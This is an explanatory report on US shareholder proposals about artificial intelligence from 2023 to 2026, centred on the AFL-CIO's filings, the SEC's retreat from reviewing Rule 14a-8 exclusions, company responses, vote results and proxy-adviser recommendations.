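# AI shareholder proposals: the AFL-CIO, other investors and their effect on companies

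## How a proposal about AI reaches the ballot

A shareholder proposal is a shareholder's request to a company, which all its shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. Investors in the United States have long used such proposals to press companies on executive pay, lobbying and climate change. Since 2023, they have also used them to ask companies including Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Netflix how they use artificial intelligence and who oversees it. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, was the most active filer of these AI proposals in 2024.

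Few shareholders attend annual meetings. Most vote by proxy, authorising someone else to cast their votes, and learn what is on the ballot from the proxy statement the company sends out beforehand. Rule 14a-8, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule dating from 1942, requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in that statement. A filer whose proposal is left out would have to pay to reach the other shareholders separately. A shareholder can qualify with as little as $2,000 of the company's stock if they have held it for at least three years. The minimum is $15,000 for stock held for at least two years and $25,000 for at least one. Each shareholder may file one proposal of up to 500 words per meeting.

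The vote is almost always advisory. State corporate law gives the board the job of running the company, and a company may leave out a proposal that is improper under state law, so filers write "shareholders request" instead of giving orders. A board can decline to act even on a majority vote, but this carries some risk because the same shareholders elect the directors.

Large investors vote at thousands of meetings a year, and many rely on a proxy adviser, a firm that studies each ballot and recommends how to vote. The main ones are ISS and Glass Lewis. At some technology companies, neither the advisers nor the big funds can decide the result, because a dual-class share structure gives the founders' shares extra votes. According to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), shares with ten votes each give the founders 60.8% of the voting power at Meta and 52.9% at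 Alphabet, though they hold less than 20% of the economic value. A 2026 proposal to abolish the structure at Meta failed with 26.5% of the vote. If the founders cast all their votes against it, at least two thirds of the other votes were in favour.

### The AFL-CIO and its index funds

The AFL-CIO had 61 member unions in May 2025, according to *AI Proxy Wars*, a sceptical account of AI proposals by Rinkerman, a lawyer. Its standing to file at Apple comes from pension money, not from being a union federation, which gives it no vote there. The money is held through the AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds, which pool the savings of pension plans and invest them in the shares that make up a stock index.

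The AFL-CIO licenses these funds. VCPost's *AFL-CIO Equity Index Fund reaches USD4 billion financial milestone* (2013) said the fund began in 2011 and reported more than $4 billion in commitments from union, public-employee and Taft-Hartley plans (which unions and employers run jointly). Stotz (2014), who ran the AFL-CIO's investment trust corporation, wrote that the total had passed $6 billion by the end of 2014 and that the fund was already using its shares to challenge companies over executive perks and severance deals. Bank of New York Mellon runs an AFL-CIO-branded stock index fund that is very probably one of these funds, since Apple's lawyers copied the bank into their correspondence about the AI proposal. The bank's filing of the Department of Labor's *Annual Return/Report of Employee Benefit Plan* (2025) lists the investors, which include pension plans for bakery workers, bricklayers,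 carpenters and the AFL-CIO's own staff.

An index fund is well suited to filing proposals because it keeps shares in the companies in its index regardless of what they do. It therefore meets the one-year holding requirement at many large companies at once.

The federation also tries to influence the people who vote. Pension trustees usually leave voting to investment managers, but the AFL-CIO (2026) reminds trustees that proxies are a plan asset, so they have a legal duty to monitor how managers vote. Its annual survey reviews how managers, mutual funds and consultants voted on selected proposals.

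### From filing to vote

The correspondence that the SEC (2024) published with its decision shows how the AFL-CIO's proposal at Apple proceeded. On September 12, 2023, the consulting firm Segal Marco Advisors wrote to Apple on behalf of the Equity Index Funds, enclosing a proposal that asked Apple to report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The firm confirmed that the funds had held at least $25,000 of Apple stock for a year, promised that someone would present the proposal at the meeting, and offered two dates for a call.

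That offer starts the negotiation, which can continue until the vote. If the company makes a commitment that satisfies the filer, the filer withdraws the proposal and shareholders don't vote on it.

A company can also try to leave the proposal out. Rule 14a-8 has thirteen grounds for doing so, and the company must send its reasons to the SEC and the filer at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement. For decades, companies used the same submission to request a no-action letter, in which SEC staff said whether they would object to the exclusion. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026) points out that no law required companies to ask, but companies and investors generally followed the staff's answer. If the staff sided with the filer, the company could go back to negotiating or print the proposal, usually with a statement from the board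 urging shareholders to vote against it.

### Apple and Disney, January 2024

On October 23, 2023, Apple asked to exclude the proposal under the ordinary business exclusion, which covers day-to-day management. The SEC had set out two tests for this exclusion in 1998. The first is whether the proposal deals with tasks so basic to running a company that shareholders cannot practically oversee them. The second is whether it micromanages the company by probing too deeply into complex matters. The first test has an exception for proposals that focus on a social policy issue so significant that it transcends ordinary business. In Staff Legal Bulletin 14L, issued in November 2021, the SEC staff had read that exception generously. They would ask whether an issue had a broad societal impact, and no longer how significant it was for the particular company.

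Apple's lawyers argued that AI was a choice of technology like any other, and cited earlier letters in which SEC staff had let utilities and a railway exclude proposals about smart meters and fuel cells. They wrote that concerns about biased hiring or lost jobs were matters of workforce management that predated AI. They conceded that some novel uses of AI could raise significant policy issues, but argued that the proposal did not focus on any of them because it covered AI across the whole business. They also argued that this breadth made the proposal micromanagement, since a full answer would have to describe product research, supply chains, building security and much else.

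The funds replied on November 20. To show that AI had become a significant issue, they pointed to hearings in Congress, a database that listed 192 AI incidents and controversies for 2023 alone, and ethical guidelines that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others had already published. They also cited the staff's refusal to let Amazon exclude proposals on facial recognition in 2019 or let Alphabet exclude one on discriminatory algorithms in 2022, and noted that the staff had treated plant closures and offshoring as significant issues long before that. In response to Apple's argument about micromanagement, they said they had left "AI" undefined so that the board could decide what to report, and had asked Apple only to disclose guidelines, not to adopt any.

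Disney had received a similar proposal from the funds and four New York City pension funds, with an added request about the board's role in overseeing AI. Its lawyers made both of Apple's arguments in the letter the SEC (2024) published. According to Tonkovic (2024), Disney also argued that using AI in creative work was a fundamental part of its business, and that the proposal would draw shareholders into complex questions of intellectual property.

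On January 3, 2024, the staff refused both requests in identical words, writing that each proposal "transcends ordinary business matters and does not seek to micromanage the Company."

The staff gave no further reasoning. These were their first answers on a new type of proposal, as Perkins Coie's *Corp Fin Doesn't Grant No-Action Relief for "AI Transparency" Proposals* noted, and at least half a dozen companies had already received one. Earlier AI cases had concerned particular products or harms, but the staff had now accepted a general request about how a company uses AI. Their guidance made the company's own circumstances largely irrelevant, so a filer could send nearly the same text to another company and expect the same answer. The AFL-CIO had AI proposals pending at four other technology companies, according to The Star's *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI* (2024).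 When Paramount tried to exclude a near copy of the Disney proposal that spring, the staff used the same sentence to refuse (SEC, 2024).

The SEC staff decided that shareholders could vote on the proposals, but took no view on whether the requested reports were a good idea. Apple put the proposal on its ballot but recommended voting against it, calling the request extremely broad and premature. The proposal did not win a majority. Disney's shareholders never voted because the filers withdrew their proposal.

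### The staff stop answering

After a little over three years, the staff replaced the generous reading on February 12, 2025, with Staff Legal Bulletin 14M, which Rinkerman quotes. They would now take "a company-specific approach in evaluating significance", so an issue could be significant at one company and ordinary business at another. They also restored older guidance on micromanagement that the 2021 bulletin had rescinded. A filer now had to show why AI mattered at the particular company, not just in general, which is presumably easier at Alphabet than at a restaurant chain. AI proposals still reached the ballot. In January 2025, Amazon asked to exclude one on how it would meet its climate commitments given the energy demand of AI data centres, and shareholders voted on it that May.

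The larger change came on November 17, 2025, when the staff announced that they would not answer no-action requests for the 2026 proxy season (the period of annual meetings, busiest from April to June), except those arguing that a proposal was improper under state law. They cited a backlog after the government shutdown. A company could still get a letter by declaring, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal. The staff would then write that they did "not object", without examining whether the declaration was right.

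SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said in July 2026 that companies' exclusions of shareholder proposals had stayed in line with earlier years across the market and that filers had brought only six lawsuits, according to *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* (Katz, Tetelbaum and Braswell, 2026). Many investors had expected companies to remove far more proposals from their ballots. Figures for individual companies partly support Atkins. Alphabet filed one exclusion notice in 2026, as in 2025, and Meta filed none, down from two. Disney printed three proposals that it thought it was entitled to leave out, and Manifest's *Mixed Messages* quotes its explanation, "given recent regulatory changes".

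Amazon is the exception, and a market-wide average hides it.

| Proposals Amazon sought to exclude | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion notices | 12 | 7 |
| SEC staff agreed with Amazon | 5 | no review |
| Filer withdrew | 3 | – |
| Went to a vote | 4 | 0 |

These counts are from Glass Lewis. Amazon sought to exclude fewer proposals than the year before and succeeded with all of them. How many of those exclusions SEC staff would have blocked is harder to say. Grogan-Fenn (2026), in *Amazon Shareholder Proposals*, considered Amazon's micromanagement arguments against two of the seven proposals open to dispute, but thought the staff might well have accepted them under the 2025 guidance.

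One of the seven concerned AI. The American Baptist Home Mission Societies, a religious investor, had asked Amazon to report on cases where its sales of AI and cloud services conflicted with its own policies on responsible AI, citing Amazon's business with Israel's military and the US Department of Homeland Security. Amazon relied on the resubmission rule, under which a proposal on substantially the same subject as earlier ones needs to have won 5% after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after three. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026) reported that the group's 2024 proposal had received 16.8%, which is enough after two votes but not after three. It is arguable whether the two proposals were on substantially the same subject. In 2024 the group had asked whether Amazon's technology contracts contributed to human rights violations, and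 in 2026 it asked whether they broke Amazon's own AI policies. The staff used to settle such questions, but Amazon's lawyers answered this one themselves on January 19, and the no-objection letter followed on January 30.

Filers whose proposals are excluded can sue or campaign against the company's directors, though both steps are much more drastic than a vote on whether to publish a report. In April 2026, SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and three other groups urged shareholders to vote against four Amazon directors over the exclusions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026).

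On August 14, 2026, the SEC's staff gave up the rest of their role, including the no-objection letters and the answers on state law. Companies must still send in their reasons for excluding a proposal 80 days ahead, but nobody at the SEC replies. Keel and colleagues think this changed little, because the staff had never checked a company's legal case before sending a no-objection letter.

### The proposal to abolish the rule

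A month later, on September 16, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Its main legal argument, in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), is that the rule exceeds the authority Congress gave it, and that state law and each company's governing documents should decide what role shareholder proposals have. A second change would let management vote other shareholders' proxies as it saw fit more often when a filer presents a proposal at the meeting that is not in the company's materials, unless those shareholders had opted out.

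Atkins had made the policy case in July, arguing that annual meetings should not be venues for political debate. He also spoke of a "tyranny of the minority": one individual was behind about 41% of the proposals that went to a vote in the 2026 season, and only 8% of that person's proposals won a majority. The SEC expects companies to save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal.

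Investors replied that the SEC had quantified the costs but not the benefits. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) collects their arguments, though McRitchie is a party to the dispute and filed one of the seven proposals Amazon excluded. The investors argue that a proposal takes up about a page in a document the company sends anyway, and lets shareholders warn the board of a risk before it causes a loss. They also argue that leaving the matter to company bylaws would give control to the boards that shareholders use proposals to question, since boards can often change bylaws without a shareholder vote. They cite research that associates passing a governance proposal with an abnormal share-price gain of 1.3%. That research covers proposals about shareholders' rights that won a majority, so it is weak support for requests for AI reports, which have a different purpose and mostly lose.

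The comment period closed on November 20, 2026. As of December 1, the SEC had not taken its final vote, which McRitchie thought could come before the 2027 proxy season. Rule 14a-8 remains in force until then.

Microsoft agreed in September to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027, whatever the SEC decides (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The promise is voluntary and does not cover shareholders at Amazon, Alphabet or Meta.

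## What the AFL-CIO and other investors asked for

Most AI proposals ask a company to publish something. *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* (Cavé, Hearon and O’Brien, 2024) counted 23 that shareholders filed at US companies between January 2023 and June 2024, and 21 of these sought a report. The other two asked Amazon and Alphabet to change which directors oversee AI. The votes are advisory, so none of the requests binds a board. If a board does agree, publishing existing guidelines takes little work, while paying an outside assessor or setting up a committee is a larger commitment.

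Filers also differ in the AI risks they raise. The AFL-CIO has mostly approached companies as employers that use AI, while Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, has approached companies that make AI products. Others have focused on data centres' energy use or on the data developers use to train AI.

### The AFL-CIO in 2024 and 2025

The AFL-CIO filed its first AI proposals for the 2024 proxy season. It asked Apple, Netflix, Warner Bros. Discovery, Disney and Comcast to report on how they use AI and to disclose any ethical guidelines they had adopted. The Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network, has the full Apple text in its resolution database under the title *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*. In their supporting statement, the AFL-CIO's funds named four harms: biased decisions about employees, mass layoffs, privacy breaches, and deepfakes that mislead voters.

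The funds' case for guidelines was partly financial. Hollywood's writers and performers had gone on strike in 2023, partly because they feared studios would replace them with AI, and the funds argued that guidelines could help Apple avoid similar costly disruption. This probably explains why they chose these five companies, since four are film and television businesses and Apple runs a streaming service.

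In addition to seeking disclosure, the funds wrote that companies should not train AI on copyrighted works or performers' voices without consent and payment, and should not use AI to replace professional writers. The resolution itself contains neither position, so shareholders who voted for it were voting only for a report.

In 2024 the AFL-CIO asked Amazon to create a board committee on the human rights risks of AI. Amazon opposed a separate request that year for a committee on public policy, saying its existing committees already provided appropriate oversight. According to PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC*, the AFL-CIO made a smaller request in 2025, dropping the committee and urging Amazon to commission an outside assessment of how its board and committees oversee the human rights risks of AI. The assessment would have tested the kind of claim Amazon had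 made about its existing committees. The board could have agreed to it without conceding that anything was wrong, because the assessor might have found the structure adequate.

The AFL-CIO credited Amazon with having guidelines on responsible AI, but cited two examples from its record. Amazon had reportedly scrapped an experimental hiring tool in 2018 after the tool learned to prefer male candidates. It had also reportedly taken over a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, which Google had dropped after its employees protested. The drone example is unusual for the AFL-CIO because it concerns Amazon as a seller of AI.

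The AFL-CIO's other 2025 proposal, to Lyft, was closer to a dispute over pay. PRI's *Human rights impact on AI deployment at Lyft Inc* records that the AFL-CIO asked the board to commission an independent human rights assessment that would identify harm to drivers and passengers and recommend remedies. It argued that using algorithms to vary fares and drivers' earnings may violate the principle of equal pay for equal work. It cited a 2023 law review article by Veena Dubal, who argued that such systems let a company pay each worker as little as the system calculates that person might accept. It also cited a study of Chicago that found higher fares in neighbourhoods with more poverty or larger non-white populations. Differences in demand could also produce that association, but Lyft had itself warned investors that flawed algorithms or biased data could lead to discrimination.

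Brandon Rees, the AFL-CIO's deputy director for corporations and capital markets, set out the thinking behind these proposals in Proxy Preview's *A Human Rights Due Diligence Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which expect companies to "know and show" that they respect human rights. Rees calls this an international obligation, although the principles are not legally binding. He draws three demands from it:

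- **Transparency.** Companies should disclose how they use AI, which he expects to build trust with employees, customers and investors.
- **Board oversight.** Directors should monitor the risks. Rees bases this on the Caremark standard in Delaware law, under which directors must set up a system that brings problems to their attention.
- **A voice for workers.** Employees should have a say in how their employer introduces AI, preferably through a union. Rees argues that companies that treat workers as partners are more likely to keep them and to gain the productivity that AI promises.

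The 2024 reports match the demand for transparency, and the Amazon proposals match the demand for oversight. None of the AFL-CIO's requests would have given workers a voice. One possible reason is that a company can more easily exclude a proposal about how it consults its staff, on the legal ground that it concerns ordinary business.

Other filers asked more directly about AI's effects on workers. In 2024, the Teamsters union asked Chipotle how it would address the effects of AI and automation on its workforce. This was the only proposal in the count by Cavé and colleagues that dealt specifically with that subject. In 2026, United for Respect, an advocacy group, asked Walmart to disclose how it evaluates the effects of AI on jobs, wages and training (Chowdhury, 2026, *Walmart shareholders oppose call for greater transparency on AI and jobs*).

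United for Respect (2026) also proposed that Amazon set up an advisory council on AI and automation, made up mainly of hourly warehouse and frontline workers. The council would review the systems Amazon uses to hire, schedule, discipline, pay and dismiss people. This was a floor proposal, which a shareholder raises at the meeting without having it printed in the proxy statement. Joan Morris, an Amazon warehouse worker in Georgia, presented it, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com Shareholders Back Board as Jassy Touts AI, AWS Growth*. It is the closest of these proposals to what Rees wanted for workers, but the AFL-CIO did not file it.

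### What the AFL-CIO filed in 2026

The AFL-CIO (2026) published a preliminary list of key votes on May 8, with 17 shareholder proposals it supported. None is labeled AI. The list includes a proposal at Walmart on immigration policy, but not the one there on AI and jobs. It is an imperfect guide to what the AFL-CIO filed, because it includes other investors' proposals and would omit any that the federation had withdrawn by then.

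The only 2026 filing that mentions AI and can be traced to the AFL-CIO asks Amazon to require an independent chair. Boardroom Alpha names the filer as the AFL-CIO Reserve Fund, a different fund from the one that filed at Apple. PRI's *Independent Chair at AMAZON.COM, INC* cites news that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chair, had become co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, an AI company he helped found. The fund argued that Prometheus could become Amazon's competitor or business partner, and noted that Amazon had signed a $2.7 billion satellite-launch agreement with Bezos's rocket company in 2022.

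Most of the argument for an independent chair at Amazon does not depend on AI. Large pension investors have long favoured independent chairs, who led 42% of S&P 500 boards in 2025, up from 29% a decade earlier. AI added a new conflict of interest to the argument. If Amazon had adopted the policy, it would have constrained the board more than any report, because directors could no longer have chosen a former executive as chair.

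The list also includes a proposal on human rights at Palantir, a data analysis company. It matches one published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of mainly religious investors. The filers, led by a congregation of Catholic sisters, object that US immigration authorities use Palantir's AI to track migrants. The AFL-CIO was therefore a supporter rather than the lead filer. The federation also recommended voting against Jonathan Rubinstein, one of the four Amazon directors whom other investors opposed over the excluded proposals.

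Between 2024 and 2026, the AFL-CIO's filings moved from how a company uses AI to how its board oversees AI, and finally to who should chair the board. Low votes in 2025 and the SEC's retreat may have contributed to the change, but the federation remained interested in AI. Its statement of principles, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called for worker input while companies develop AI and negotiated protections when they deploy it. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported that leaders of the federation's 65 member unions demanded significant regulation at their June 2026 convention. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, said in Semafor's *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake* that unions would try to influence state and local legislation. Unlike advisory shareholder votes, laws and union contracts can compel an employer to consult its workers.

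### Arjuna, Trillium and the makers of AI

In 2023 and 2024, Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to report on the risks of misinformation and disinformation that AI generates or spreads. At Microsoft, it asked for the report to cover risks to the company's operations and finances as well as to public welfare. The people at risk are mainly users and voters, and the companies could reduce the risk by changing what their products generate or circulate.

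The AFL-CIO's standard request could apply to almost any large employer, while Arjuna's makes sense only at a company that builds AI systems or distributes what they produce. At Apple, the media companies and Lyft, the AFL-CIO asked how the companies used AI in their own businesses. At Apple it also mentioned deepfakes, and its 2025 Amazon proposal covered both the development and the use of AI.

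In 2026, Vancity Investment Management asked Alphabet for a third-party assessment of what more the company could do to limit false information. Arjuna had earlier asked Alphabet for a company report on the same subject. Vancity could also cite existing allegations of harm. Plaintiffs in the United States and Brazil had sued Google over falsehoods from its AI, and Google had removed its Gemma model from one platform after a US senator said the model had invented criminal allegations about her.

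In 2022 and 2023, Trillium Asset Management asked Alphabet for figures on how the algorithms behind its services target advertisements, how often they make errors and how they affect users' speech. In 2024, it moved from disclosure to board structure, asking Alphabet to amend the charter of the board's audit and compliance committee to make clear that the committee is responsible for overseeing AI. This would establish which directors are accountable if something goes wrong, without disclosing anything technical. The AFL-CIO was about to move from board structure to disclosure at Amazon.

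Several filers made narrower or more familiar requests. New York City's pension funds asked Paramount in 2024 to report on its use of AI, its ethical guidelines and the board's role. SHARE, a Canadian shareholder group, asked Apple about the human rights risks of targeted advertising and UnitedHealth about its use and oversight of AI. Mercy Investment Services, a Catholic investor, asked Meta three years in a row for an outside report on the human rights effects of targeted advertising.

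### Data centres and training data

The proposals on data centres began with people connected to Amazon's workforce. Emily Cunningham, Eliza Pan and Maren Costa filed the 2025 proposal, according to correspondence published by the SEC (2025), and ICCR lists Amazon Employees for Climate Justice as the lead. They asked Amazon to explain how it would meet its climate commitments despite AI's growing energy demand. Amazon had promised net-zero emissions by 2040, but utilities in Virginia, where it has many data centres, were planning new gas plants. The small nuclear reactors Amazon was investing in would not deliver power until the early 2030s.

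The request is a single sentence, but Amazon's lawyers counted six questions in the supporting statement. They argued that the proposal would micromanage the company because answering those questions would require detailed work by engineers and scientists. The SEC staff did not accept this argument.

For 2026, Mercy and Brian Kariger, a shareholder represented by the non-profit As You Sow, filed the proposal again at Amazon. Meta and Alphabet received the same request. Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026) lists As You Sow, Mercy, Trillium and Presbyterian Life & Witness as the filers at the three companies. Kelly Poole of As You Sow wanted technology companies to ensure that nobody builds new fossil fuel plants to power their data centres, which goes much further than asking for a report.

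On the same 2026 ballot, the conservative National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) asked Amazon what its climate commitments had cost since 2019 and whether the board had reconsidered them in view of AI's growing energy needs. The NLPC feared that the commitments would make AI more expensive, while the other group of filers feared that AI would make Amazon miss its climate goals.

A year earlier, National Legal and Policy Center's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight* (2025) had warned that AI developers were running short of public data and might turn to unethical or illegal sources. The group wanted Amazon to report on this risk each year. Its evidence, which PRI's *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM, INC* reproduces, was mostly about customer data: employees with too much access to it, Alexa recordings shared with advertisers, and a chatbot that had reportedly leaked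 confidential information. This suggests poor control of data, but does not show that Amazon trained AI on data it had no right to use. The request closely resembles Arjuna's at Microsoft. Both investors asked about risks to operations, finances and public welfare, and what the company was doing about them.

| Filer | Company | Year | Request | Harm named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | Apple, Netflix, Warner Bros. Discovery, Disney, Comcast | 2024 | Report on AI use and any ethical guidelines | At Apple: bias, layoffs, loss of privacy, deepfakes |
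| AFL-CIO | Amazon | 2024 | New board committee | Human rights violations |
| AFL-CIO | Amazon | 2025 | Outside assessment of board oversight | Biased hiring, surveillance, military use |
| AFL-CIO | Lyft | 2025 | Outside human rights assessment | Discrimination in pay and fares |
| AFL-CIO | Amazon | 2026 | Independent chair | Conflict of interest over Bezos's AI company |
| Arjuna | Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta | 2023–24 | Report on risks | False information |
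| Trillium | Alphabet | 2022–23 | Report on algorithms | Errors, effects on users' speech |
| Trillium | Alphabet | 2024 | Change to committee charter | Unclear responsibility for AI |
| Amazon Employees for Climate Justice | Amazon | 2025 | Report on meeting climate goals | Emissions from data centres |
| As You Sow, Mercy, Trillium, Presbyterian Life & Witness | Amazon, Meta, Alphabet | 2026 | Report on meeting climate goals | Emissions from data centres |
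| NLPC | Amazon | 2025 | Yearly report on training data | Unethical or illegal use of data |
| NLPC | Amazon | 2026 | Report on the cost of climate goals | Higher energy costs |

### How boards replied

When AI proposals went to a vote, boards recommended rejecting them. They commonly argued that existing policies already dealt with the problem and that a report would disclose strategic information. Amazon's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) adds that the cost of carrying out shareholder proposals outweighs the benefit in the vast majority of cases, and that some filers seem to be after publicity or donations.

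The AFL-CIO's proposal at Apple stands up fairly well to both common arguments, that existing policies are enough and that disclosure would reveal company strategy. Candriam, an asset manager that supported the proposal, found that Apple's guidelines broadly covered the social issues the funds had raised but did not specifically address the harm AI could do. For example, a general ban on discrimination applies to a hiring algorithm, but shareholders cannot learn from it whether anyone checks the algorithm for bias. The proposal also let Apple leave out proprietary information. An account of where Apple uses AI might still have been useful to competitors, but the objection about strategy is weaker because Apple would have decided what to omit. For the same reason, shareholders might have received a rather thin report.

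Arjuna's proposal at Microsoft is more vulnerable to the argument about existing policies. Glass Lewis and ISS, which supported most of the AI proposals they are known to have assessed in this period, both concluded that Microsoft had already disclosed enough. However, they were judging its disclosure, not whether its safeguards work. The argument about strategy seems weaker here, because a company can describe its precautions against false information without revealing its product plans. It would have a better reason to withhold details of its detection methods, because publishing them could help people evade detection.

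The filers of a proposal on Amazon's data centres asked how the company would reach net zero while its energy use grew. In its 2026 reply, the board described more efficient chips, better cooling and more than 700 carbon-free energy projects. It also said that carbon intensity, or emissions relative to the size of the business, had fallen by 4% in 2024 while the business grew by 11%. Together, those figures imply that total emissions rose by 6% or 7%. Glass Lewis (2025) had called Amazon's climate disclosures robust the year before, but the board's reply did not explain how the company would reach net zero.

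The American Baptist Home Mission Societies' proposal, which Amazon kept off the 2026 ballot, would have tested more directly whether the company's policies are adequate. PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence* shows that the filer would have measured Amazon's sales against the company's own commitments to fairness, privacy and safety.

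## How proxy advisers and investors voted, 2023 to 2026

No AI proposal won a majority in the proxy seasons from 2023 to 2026. The AFL-CIO's proposal at Netflix came closest, with 43.3% of the vote in June 2024. Few AI proposals have received more than 20% since then.

### The results

Companies must report their vote counts to the SEC within days of the meeting, but people calculate percentages from them in different ways. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2025) records about 1.55 billion votes for the 2025 proposal on data centres, 6.17 billion against and 55 million abstentions. The proposal therefore won 20.1% of the votes cast for or against. GeekWire (2025) reported 19.9%, roughly the result if the total includes abstentions. ICCR's *Amazon 2025 Shareholder Proposals* (2025) lists 23.2%, because ICCR left out the founders' shares to show how other shareholders voted. The percentages in this table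 include founders' shares and leave out abstentions.

| Company | Filer | Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | AFL-CIO | AI use and guidelines | 43.3% | | |
| Apple | AFL-CIO | AI use and guidelines | 37.5% | | |
| Warner Bros. Discovery | AFL-CIO | AI use and guidelines | over 20% | | |
| Amazon | AFL-CIO | Board oversight of AI | under 10% | 10.3% | |
| Lyft | AFL-CIO | Human rights assessment | | 13.0% | |
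| Meta | Arjuna | False information | 10–20% | | |
| Alphabet | Arjuna (2024), Vancity (2026) | False information | 10–20% | | 9.3% |
| Alphabet | Trillium (2024) | Audit committee's duties | under 10% | | 3.7% |
| Alphabet | NLPC | Training data | | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Meta | NLPC | Training data | | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Apple | NLPC | Training data | | 11.6% | |
| Amazon | NLPC | Training data | | 10.8% | |
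| Amazon | Climate groups | Data centres and climate goals | | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Meta | Climate groups | Data centres and climate goals | | 3.3% | 6.9% |
| Alphabet | Climate groups | Data centres and climate goals | | | 7.4% |
| Digital Realty | NorthStar | Data centres' water use | | 10.4% | 22.5% |

The AFL-CIO's two best results, at Netflix and Apple, were high even compared with votes on more familiar proposals. According to Netflix's *Form 8-K* (2024), a proposal to improve shareholders' right to call special meetings won 45.7%, only slightly more than the AI proposal at the same meeting. Apple reported 3.33 billion votes for the AI proposal and 5.55 billion against, a higher share in favor than a proposal on racial and gender pay gaps received (31.1%).

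Netflix's board had called the request vague because it defined neither AI nor the parts of the business to cover, according to Governance Intelligence's *AI ethics proposal attracts support among Netflix shareholders* (2024). That breadth may have helped the proposal, because shareholders worried about copyright, layoffs or deepfakes could all vote for it without telling the board what to do. Requests to change the board's own structure did much worse, which Cavé and colleagues attribute to investors who find such proposals too prescriptive.

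### What ISS and Glass Lewis advised

The proxy advisers mostly supported AI proposals in 2023 and 2024. Cavé and colleagues found that Glass Lewis supported 17 of the 20 that went to a vote, and that ISS supported six of the seven for which they knew its recommendation. Both firms tended to favour disclosure about risks material to the company. Both opposed Arjuna's proposal at Microsoft, and Glass Lewis also opposed the AFL-CIO's request for a new committee at Amazon.

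Glass Lewis was more selective a year later. Its *Proxy Paper* (2025), which advised clients on Amazon's annual meeting, recommended voting for the NLPC's proposal on training data and against both the AFL-CIO's proposal and the one on data centres. Glass Lewis thought a report on training data would help shareholders understand how Amazon manages AI risks. It found Amazon's disclosures on data centres adequate after comparing them with Meta's and Alphabet's.

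Glass Lewis believes management and directors should usually decide what to report on environmental and social matters, unless there is evidence of serious misconduct or poor oversight. A filer therefore has to show a gap in what the company discloses, not just that the subject matters. Since 2025, Glass Lewis' guidelines have also covered directors' oversight of AI. If poor oversight has caused shareholders material harm, the firm may recommend voting against the directors responsible.

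ISS pulled back much further. The table below shows how often it supported environmental and social proposals, excluding those from conservative groups. The figures come from Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, written for Alliance Advisors, which advises companies on shareholder votes.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share ISS supported | 72% | 62% | 50% | 55% | 13% | 18% |

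Until 2026, ISS's written policy was to generally support shareholder proposals on human rights, climate, diversity and political contributions. For 2026, it changed the policy to judge them case by case. Westcott thinks this only brought the policy into line with what ISS was already doing, which seems right, since its support had collapsed a year earlier.

ISS still backed some AI proposals. At Alphabet in 2026, it supported the NLPC's proposal on training data and opposed three from left-leaning filers, one each on false information, surveillance and censorship, and the audit committee's duties. It also supported the NLPC's proposal at Meta. The NLPC, a conservative group that opposes most environmental and social proposals, had thus become the filer of AI proposals most likely to win the advisers' support. It asked for the kind of risk report they had favoured in 2024.

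It is hard to measure how many votes a recommendation changes. *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, found that social proposals averaged 34% support with ISS's backing and 10% without it. Cooley warns that this is a correlation. ISS presumably backs the proposals with the best arguments, which would do better anyway. Alphabet's 2026 ballot offers a closer comparison because the same shareholders voted on every item. The NLPC's proposal received 12.3% with ISS's backing, and Vancity's proposal on false information received 9.3% without it. The difference is small even after allowing for the founders' votes.

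The advisers were also under political pressure. Texas, Indiana and Kansas passed laws requiring them to disclose more when they recommend voting against a board, although federal courts have for now blocked the states from enforcing these laws against ISS and Glass Lewis. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14366, directing the SEC to reconsider its rules on proxy advisers and antitrust and labour officials to look into the firms. The order came too late to have caused the drop in support during the 2025 season, but Congress and state attorneys general were already investigating the firms by then.

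Glass Lewis responded by changing its business. In May 2025, it said it would help clients write their own voting policies and, from 2026, offer policies written by other organisations, according to *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2025). That October, it announced it would stop issuing house recommendations in 2027. Filers will then have no single Glass Lewis recommendation to win and will have to persuade more investors one at a time.

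### How the largest investors voted

Three large European investors announced before the vote that they would support the AFL-CIO's proposal at Apple: Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and the British asset managers Legal & General and abrdn. Norges Bank and Legal & General were Apple's eighth and tenth largest shareholders.

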